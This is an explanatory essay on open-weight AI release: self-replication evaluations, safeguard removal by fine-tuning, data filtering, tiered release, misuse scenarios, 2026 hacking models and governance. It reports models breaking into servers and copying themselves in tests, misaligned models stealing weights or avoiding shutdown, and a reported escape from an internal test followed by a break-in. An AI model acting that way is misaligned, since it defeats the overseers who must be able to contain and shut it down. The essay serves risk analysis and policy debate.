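Shutting down a model would be much harder if it could copy itself to new machines. AISI's RepliBench tests break this ability into parts. In one task, a model has to get past security measures to copy a set of weights to another server. In others, it has to pass an identity check with forged pictures, or set up working copies of itself across a network.

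The research group Palisade tested whether AI models could break into another machine and start a copy of themselves there, according to a secondhand account on the website Live in the Future. The open-weight Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, did so in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed a Qwen model instead. Each copy had instructions to find another machine and break in, so the test did not show whether the models would do this unasked.

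To spread, a closed model such as Claude would first have to steal its own weights from the company that guards them, while an open-weight model such as Qwen could download its weights like anyone else. A misaligned closed model could also use published weights by running an open model elsewhere to carry on its work.

### Are closed models any safer?

Somebody could steal or leak a closed model's weights, or the model could copy them to an outside server itself. A misaligned model could also do enormous damage without leaving the company's servers, where it would have more computing power than almost any outsider could provide. The most capable models are usually closed, so if misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, the first disaster is more likely to start inside a leading company than with a downloaded copy of an open model.

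When Dickson discussed this with safety researchers in 2024, most were much less worried about open models than about the leading laboratories. They expected the laboratories to stay far enough ahead to encounter the problem first and warn everyone, so that developers and governments could keep similar models closed. Dickson thinks this relies on too many things going right. A company might not report a problem in a model it hasn't released, and researchers don't agree on what would count as a serious warning. Even after a clear warning, a single developer who kept publishing would put everyone at risk, so governments would have to agree on worldwide rules before open models caught up. Open models' lag has shrunk since Dickson wrote this, which makes the last objection considerably stronger.

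A better reply, which doesn't depend on anyone being warned, is that defenders with stronger models that follow instructions can use them to find and contain a weaker misaligned one. With a three-month lag and METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the best public closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open ones can. That lead might be enough to protect computer networks, where a defender can fix a flaw before the weaker model finds it, but it might not be enough against harms that are far easier to start than to stop, such as the spread of an engineered virus. The reply also assumes that the defenders' models are aligned, which the leading companies are still trying to achieve.

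Open release can help outside researchers find misalignment. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model, and some kinds of research need the weights. But a defect found after release can be fixed in the next model, not in all the existing copies of the current one. A developer can get part of the benefit by giving the weights to vetted researchers before release, though fewer people would then be looking for defects.

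Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That is a reasonable description of the evidence. But the concern about releasing weights that cannot be recalled is about what would happen after a mistake nobody has yet made on a large scale, so the lack of past cases is weak reassurance about a new kind of model.

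### Safeguards meant to survive release

The premise that users can remove a released model's safeguards would fail if a safeguard could survive release. Filtering the training data has come closest to achieving this so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full set of documents and others after removing biology text that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one of the two main tests of weapons-related biology.

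The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. By comparison, Casper and colleagues found that even the best safeguards added after the main training fail within several hundred steps when outside teams test them. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles disabled some of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

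O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models were small, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could still use a dangerous fact if someone supplied a document containing it. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents. The researchers also concede that running 10,000 training steps isn't much harder for anyone who can run a hundred. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data, since the fairly harmless research material they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

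Filtering is more fundamentally limited against misalignment, because it seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies. Two other groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge. An aim such as avoiding shutdown is a tendency, so filtering could make a misaligned model less dangerous by keeping it ignorant of virology, but the model would still be misaligned.

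Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that its safeguards would fail and measured how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version that no longer refused requests, and then versions that were as good as possible at biology or hacking. The researchers had in mind an adversary with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They mainly compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields.

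In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than an updated DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from existing open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

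The comparison with other open models may overstate the risk gpt-oss adds, because only gpt-oss got the extra training and the others might have scored higher with it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly riskier than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump. A developer who looks only at marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what already exists) would approve every one of them.

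These tests are also much less informative about misalignment than about misuse. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a third category of severe risk, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far below the threshold. That was a fair reason in August 2025, but the developer of a much stronger model couldn't assume it still applied. The tests also measured what a determined person could get the model to do, whereas a misaligned model might do things nobody asked for.

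OpenAI's filtering results were less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. The company removed roughly half of the data from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. This is probably because half of the material on a subject is enough to learn most of it. Casper and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that filtering can work, but that its success depends heavily on how developers do it.

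Progress in 2026 has been modest. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing maliciously trained versions before release. One newer idea is to confine dangerous abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can leave those modules out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only on a small scale. The American AI company Thinking Machines describes a related research programme in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, but it is still studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence at all.

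### Tiered release and the evidence it needs

A tiered scheme requires developers to produce evidence before each step towards publication, which keeps the option to stop open for longer. *Beyond the Binary* proposed such a scheme in 2025, arguing that developers should publish a model only if they can show credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, set out a more detailed version in 2026.

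| Zone | What the evidence shows | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others maliciously alter | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take specific precautions | Releases the model in stages, restricts it to approved users, or offers it as a hosted service while deciding |
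| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends the release |

To place a model in a zone, the developer needs results from worst-case tests like OpenAI's, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary for any open-weight release. They also ask for an estimate of how long the safeguards would last and a comparison with what existing tools can do. Auditors need full access to the weights. The developer has to repeat the affected tests if it later changes the training data or gives the model new tools. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor them.

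Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai gave more people access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In the worked example's terms, the early stages reduce the loss from waiting, because many users can use the model while testing continues.

Other intermediate steps are further from practical use. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model down and that attackers might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that only works on inputs the developer has approved. Current methods for this handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

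The framework has two weaknesses as a defence against misaligned models. It takes its red line for loss of control from a companion document without explaining how open release would affect that risk, and it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model was safe in this respect. A developer would at least need to know whether the model behaves the same way when it has no sign of being tested, whether it keeps the same aims after ordinary fine-tuning, and whether altered versions can copy themselves to new machines. The first is the hardest to establish, for the reason Krueger gives.

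The scheme is also voluntary, and its thresholds depend on judgement. Tse and colleagues call for outside audits and the most intensive testing when an open model is more capable than the best closed ones. Open models rarely reach that point while they trail by several months. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If Z.ai put a model in the red zone and held it back, a less cautious competitor could publish an equivalent a few months later without running any of the tests.

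## Whether wide access leads to catastrophic misuse or better defence

Once a less cautious competitor publishes a dangerous model, extortion gangs and hospital security staff can download it on the same day. Scenarios give two main accounts of what happens next. In one, a few destructive people among millions of users are enough to cause a catastrophe. In the other, defenders use the warning they get from closed models, and later the open model itself, to defeat most attacks.

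### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

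Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment changes one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises that such a bomb is possible and wants to keep it secret. But he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which spreads the secret. If the US government closes the physics departments, the expelled students try to guess what the danger is, and some guess right. Scientists abroad discover the method anyway. After the first cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, but some people have already hidden theirs.

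This goes so badly because of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things. Countries can't reliably solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

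A technology can be catastrophic without being very easy to use if a single use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

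Some scenarios, such as the British government's "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and the Centre for Future Generations' "Decentralised mayhem", treat a capable open model as the black ball. The comparison partly fits, because copies of a model spread freely and nobody can recall them. But someone who downloads a model still needs other things to do harm, such as a laboratory or a way into a network. And unlike a homemade nuclear bomb, which can't protect a city, a hacking model can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

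Bostrom's argument also gives little support to closed models as a permanent solution. If other developers can cheaply rebuild an ability, keeping the first model closed only delays its spread, just as Szilard's silence would have. Bostrom thinks that general protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. The narrower measure he suggests for biology would work roughly like a closed AI service, because a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody could buy a synthesis machine.

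### Preparing before access arrives

Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But Toner disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments must therefore indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective as that ability got cheaper.

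Toner would instead treat the adaptation buffer as time to prepare. For hacking, that could mean training the people who run power grids and waterworks, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability a little, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that work starts before any model has it. But Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

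Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by when they interrupt an attack. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and get into its files. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are less useful (remedy). All three measures still work if the criminal has the best open model.

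In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filtration and more secure software, preferably ones that don't give a central authority more power. Buterin goes further than Toner, whose approach prepares for a particular threat once people can see it coming, because he wants to make attacks harder in general. His approach is also an alternative to the surveillance Bostrom discusses, which could itself become a tool of oppression.

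Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting access can make society less safe. If everyone depends on a few closed models, those models become single points of failure. A request for a persuasive email also looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences elsewhere, such as in the recipient's email filter. This argument is convincing for email but less so for engineered viruses, because most of the equivalents of the email filter, such as clean indoor air and fast vaccine production, don't yet exist on the necessary scale.

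### A simple model of incidents

The disagreement is partly about numbers. If nobody has prepared, the expected number of successful attacks per month is

*R* = *N* × *m* × *a* × *s*

where *N* is the number of people able to run the model, *m* the share who want to do harm, *a* the number of attacks each of them attempts per month, and *s* the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a million people can run the model and one in 100,000 is malicious, which makes ten attackers. If each tries twice a month and succeeds 10% of the time, there are two successful attacks a month. (These figures are invented, as are those in the table below.)

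Now suppose defenders start work when the closed model appears, protect targets at a steady rate and finish after *T* months. An open model arrives after *L* months. If *L* is at least *T*, defenders finish in time and there are no incidents. Otherwise, the expected total is

*R* × (*T* − *L*)² / 2*T*

| Example | Time to defend | Incidents with a 3-month lag | Incidents with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
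| Browser that updates itself | 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| Bank payment checks | 12 months | 7 | 3 |
| Old hospital equipment | 36 months | 30 | 25 |
| Buildings and factories for stopping epidemics | 120 months | 114 | 108 |

Doubling the lag prevents more than half of the incidents if defence takes a year, but only about 5% if it takes ten years. A delay of a few months is therefore not a reliable safeguard if defence is expected to be slow. Open models are less of a concern if defence is expected to be quick, and the delay makes the largest proportional difference when defence is neither slow nor quick.

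The table uses the same attack rate in every row to isolate the effect of timing, but a realistic rate for biological attacks would be far lower. If it were one success per hundred years, the chance of at least one success before the defences were finished would be almost 5% with a three-month lag and about 4.4% with a six-month lag. A 5% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is much worse than seven certain bank frauds, so a scenario also needs to specify how much harm one success does.

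The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that attackers don't look for targets that are still unprotected. It may also be too pessimistic, because publishing the AI model could help defenders work faster. If publication doubled the speed of the remaining work on hospital equipment, a three-month lag would lead to about 15 incidents, compared with 25 for a six-month lag and no speed-up. So an earlier release can be safer if it helps defenders enough. A developer might get the same benefit without giving attackers access by letting defenders use a closed model early, but only if enough defenders get access.

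### Software, fraud and biology

Software can be fixed quickly. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The industry's usual timetable is slower. People who find a flaw generally publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. If a fix takes nearly 90 days and users then have 45 days to install it, the whole process takes about four and a half months. AISI's measured lag in hacking is four to seven months, so this timetable would be slightly too slow if the lag were only four months.

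Fraud is easier to contain because a bank can change its procedures without waiting for anyone to redesign a product. It can delay unusual transfers, ring customers back on a known number and refund some losses. Banks can also use AI. Mythos Preview helped staff at one bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

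Biological defences are slow, but attacks are also harder. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, gives mixed evidence. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But when 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage task. The laboratory result is more relevant to an attack, though it is reassuring only about models of that age. In August 2026, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses. They were experts with specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory, so this is stronger evidence about what a state could do than about what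 a lone terrorist could do.

### Marginal risk and many small steps

The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, depends on the attacker. CSIS compares the things an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. A state with its own virologists already has most of the rungs, so a model that explains virology may add little. A novice learns much more from the same model but may still lack materials, equipment and practice. To estimate marginal risk, evaluators therefore have to specify the attacker and identify what the model provides that the attacker lacks.

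This prevents people from blaming a model for information that anyone could find in a library. It also makes the result depend on the baseline, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on one. For example, under its policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By that standard, a developer could publish any model that matches the best closed one. But if only vetted companies can use the closed model, publishing an equivalent gives criminals something they couldn't get before, so the marginal risk is large even though the frontier hasn't moved.

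Small increases can also add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success, and every release raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. No single developer adds much, but after 24 releases the chance is almost 10%.

If every developer justifies its own release by pointing to a rival's, nobody measures the total risk. A sensible remedy is to compare each release both with what attackers can already get and with a fixed limit, such as what hospitals or DNA suppliers can currently withstand. Once the total risk nears that limit, developers could no longer justify another release just by showing that it adds little risk.

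### What happened in 2026

The hacking models of 2026 provide the best test so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

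Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model, giving it first to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In October it moved to three levels of vetted access for security professionals.

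The partners quickly found more flaws than people could fix. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found over 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and some of them asked the company to slow down. The disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives the position on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
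| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. In May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon. The November figures include minor flaws, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that maintainers are catching up. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without outside review may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding duplicates. However, a released fix protects only the users who install it.

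Companies that own their code have fixed flaws much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, but the difference is plausible because a company can assign its own staff to repairs instead of waiting for volunteers.

Open models caught up with much of the April jump. Kimi K3's weights came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed their simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. A gang can try ten times, although on a real network the failures might alert someone. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks. Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so defenders probably had about seven months between the April jump and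 an open equivalent, at least for this kind of attack. This roughly fits Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. Other open developers may have done less. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests.

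Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with them that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. That may be right in the long run, but seven months gave browser makers and large companies, though not most volunteer projects, enough time to fix many flaws.

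The clearest evidence of harm from open models comes from reports, cited by Bernardi and colleagues, of people using them to make fake sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material. Public evidence linking an open model to a major cyberattack is much weaker. OpenAI's closed models carried out the most prominent AI break-in of 2026, at Hugging Face, after escaping from an internal test. The limited evidence of cyberattacks using open models is only weakly reassuring, because nobody monitors downloaded copies and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month by early December.

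### When each story is plausible

Catastrophic misuse is most plausible if one successful attack can do enormous and irreversible damage, the model supplies the last thing many attackers lack, and defences take years longer to build than the capability takes to become widely available. Engineered viruses meet the first and third conditions but, on present evidence, probably not the second. Better models, cheaper equipment or automated laboratories could change that. Catastrophe from hacking is also plausible if a single attack could disable power or water for months, though most attacks do far less damage.

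For wide access to improve defence, defenders need early enough warning and the ability to act on it. That is already plausible for browsers and much bank fraud. For old hospital equipment and volunteer-run software, finding the flaws is no longer the main difficulty, so a hopeful scenario should explain who writes, pays for and installs the fixes. A longer lag would help only if people used the extra time. American guidelines for screening DNA orders were due for an update in August 2025, but CSIS reports that the government still hadn't finished it a year later.

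## Whether fast diffusion spreads power, and what governments can still do

Supporters of fast diffusion often expect it to produce a multipolar world, in which several independent actors hold comparable AI power. Stanford FSI reports that control over AI within national borders, once a niche concern, is now a priority for many governments. A model that anyone can download looks like a cheap way to get that control.

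The expectation that fast diffusion will spread power depends on four assumptions, none of which is entirely true: that anyone with the weights can put them to full use, that published models are about as good as the best ones, that a lag of a few months makes little difference, and that nobody can cut off the supply.

### Why the same weights don't give equal power

Running many copies of a model takes a lot of computing power, which few countries have. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. If every country had the same weights and used all its machines to run them, the United States could run five copies for every one that China ran. Fast diffusion therefore equalises abilities that need only a few copies, such as finding flaws in software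 or advising a ministry, much more than those that need millions, such as replacing a large part of the workforce.

Falling prices help spread older abilities. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. But Gomes points out that training has not become cheap in the same way, so most countries still depend on models that others train.

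The strongest models may also stay private, so a country that downloads the best open model could be much further behind the leading companies than the three-month lag suggests. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models won't remain free to download either.

How much a small lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. It may matter little for ordinary business, where *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A small lead matters more in research if AI speeds that research up. Suppose automated research makes the leader progress five times as fast as today, while a follower with less computing power progresses two and a half times as fast. In six months, the leader makes 30 months of progress at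 today's pace and the follower makes 15, so a three-month lead grows to 18 months. If the leader published the model that does the research, the follower could run it too, and most of the remaining difference would come from computing power.

Even an 18-month lead would give a country power over others only if it could turn that lead into something like a reliable missile defence before its rivals reacted. Rivals with nuclear weapons or skilled saboteurs have ways to interfere. A small lead could be decisive, but only if research speeds up a great deal, the leader keeps its best model to itself, and its rivals respond too late.

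A country that escapes dependence on American services may come to depend on Chinese weights, as much of the world does in the "Open Frontier" scenario. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy and argues that China gives the weights away to sell everything around them. This dependence is looser than relying on a hosted service, because existing copies keep working. But if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the newest models a year from now will handle tasks ten times as long as today's can, and a country limited to today's weights would miss that improvement.

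So fast diffusion would probably leave the United States and China far ahead, while making many other countries more capable and harder to coerce. A scenario with several equal powers needs chips to spread as well as model weights.

### What slow diffusion could lead to

The opposite fear is that slow diffusion gives a few companies or governments power that nobody can check. An episode in June 2026 shows how this might work. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A single government directive to one company was enough to end everyone's access, which would have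 been impossible if users had downloaded the models.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* describes individuals as facing a choice between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The parallel concern about governments is darker. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse orders or leak them. A ruler with a large AI workforce would need far fewer people, and if nobody else had comparable AI, opponents would have little means of resisting.

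Open weights are only a partial remedy for this. A government with most of the country's data centres can run far more copies of the open model than its critics can. Courts, elections and outside audits can also restrain the owner of a closed model, and three companies are easier to inspect than three thousand. Competition between closed companies gives customers some protection against high prices, though it didn't help those who lost access in June. The fear seems most justified if one company or state is more than a year ahead, can automate most work, and operates in secret. If the lag is three months, outsiders at least have a model that is nearly as good.

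### Which rules work at which lag

If the lag is two years, a dangerous ability stays inside a few companies for two years. During that time, a government can cover nearly everyone who has it by requiring those companies to test their models, guard the weights and check their customers. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and puts extra duties on its developer.

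With a three-month lag, the same rules cover only the first three months. Gomes notes that the most dangerous alterations, such as removing safeguards, fall far below the computing thresholds that trigger a developer's duties. Rules then have to reach other people:

- **Users**, through criminal law and liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy altered models can be liable for the damage.
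- **Hosts**, meaning cloud companies that run open models for customers. They can check identities, watch for abuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise favours focusing on firms that provide access to models.
- **Hardware suppliers**, who can record who buys advanced chips. Gomes also wants chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing, but concedes that older chips and civil liberties are problems.

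Regulating hosts is useful while the best open models need at least a large server to run. But models small enough for home computers match the performance of frontier models within about a year, and rules for hosts don't cover models that people run at home, so even this approach only delays the spread of capabilities.

A three-month lag also gives governments little time to act. Beijing opened a 30-day consultation on new export controls on October 16, 2026. Before the consultation closed, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model so far.

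### The nonproliferation strategy

A well-known plan for slowing the spread is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. One of its three pillars is nonproliferation, meant to keep catastrophic abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would keep track of advanced chips much as they keep track of uranium, and would help companies protect their weights from theft. Developers would build in safeguards and check who their customers are. (The other pillars are competitiveness and deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.)

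The strategy assumes that rival powers share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, as they did with nuclear weapons. Some evidence supports this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry wants its new controls partly to prevent misuse of AI that can write malware on its own. In September the United States and China also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

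Toner objects that controls on a given ability must become more invasive as that ability gets cheaper. Tracking chips has a further weakness, because rogue actors need the least hardware. A state that wants to automate its research needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but a terrorist group might need only one rented server for a few weeks. Chip tracking therefore works better against rival states than against the people this pillar mainly targets, unless the companies that rent out servers also check their customers.

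The plan also has to deal with people who want to publish their models. An analysis in Lawfare argues that sanctions and export bans restrict what Chinese developers can get without changing their reasons for building and releasing models. Chinese cities, for instance, compete to subsidise AI developers, and Beijing offers developers vouchers for computing power. Another Lawfare article disputes the idea that the United States can capture most of AI's economic gains by denying its best models to rivals. This objection applies to denying models for economic advantage and does little to weaken the case for keeping virus-design tools from terrorists.

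### Withholding a model that others may publish

Suppose a company has a dangerous model and expects other people to get an equivalent sooner or later. Commey built a welfare model to work out when society gains if the company holds back. It compares four policies:

- keeping the model on a controlled service
- giving selected defenders a head start, then publishing with safeguards
- publishing with safeguards at once
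- publishing with minimal restrictions at once.

The people who might use the model are well-resourced attackers, opportunists who would misuse it only if that were easy, and defenders. Each policy gets a score:

*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) [*b* − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the yearly benefit to other users, including privacy and competition, and *H* is the yearly expected harm. The discount rate *ρ* gives later years less weight, and *I* is a one-time loss from publishing weights that nobody can recall. Harm rises when attackers gain on defenders, and opportunists add to it.

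The main result is that withholding delays only people who have no other route to the ability. If an actor finds substitutes at rate *λ*, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year and a defender has a 50% chance, so publishing would add more for defenders. The advantage reverses if defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers. At rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, publishing adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders.

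This doesn't settle whether to publish, because opportunists have few other ways to get the ability, and publishing gives them nearly all of it. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that publishing can become better than control once attackers find substitutes quickly enough. But if opportunistic misuse is severe, control can remain better no matter how quickly attackers find substitutes.

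The trade-off is easiest to calculate in Commey's case of a hostile state that already has an equivalent model, because the state drops out of the comparison. With Commey's illustrative values, in arbitrary units, publishing with safeguards has these effects:

| Effect of publishing | Per year |
|---|---|
| Benefit to other users | +0.26 |
| Extra misuse by opportunists | −0.21 |
| Loss from being unable to recall the weights (0.38 once, at a discount rate of 0.35) | −0.13 |
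| Total before counting defenders | −0.08 |

Publishing is better if defenders use the model to prevent more than 0.08 of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as bad, they would have to prevent about 0.29.

Commey first compared all four policies using the illustrative values, without assuming that any state already had the model. A 1.72-year head start for defenders did best, narrowly ahead of immediately publishing with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, control in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and control's share rose to 32% when Commey widened the ranges. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more than the attackers' speed. Control did best in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range, but in 38% of cases in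 the highest quarter.

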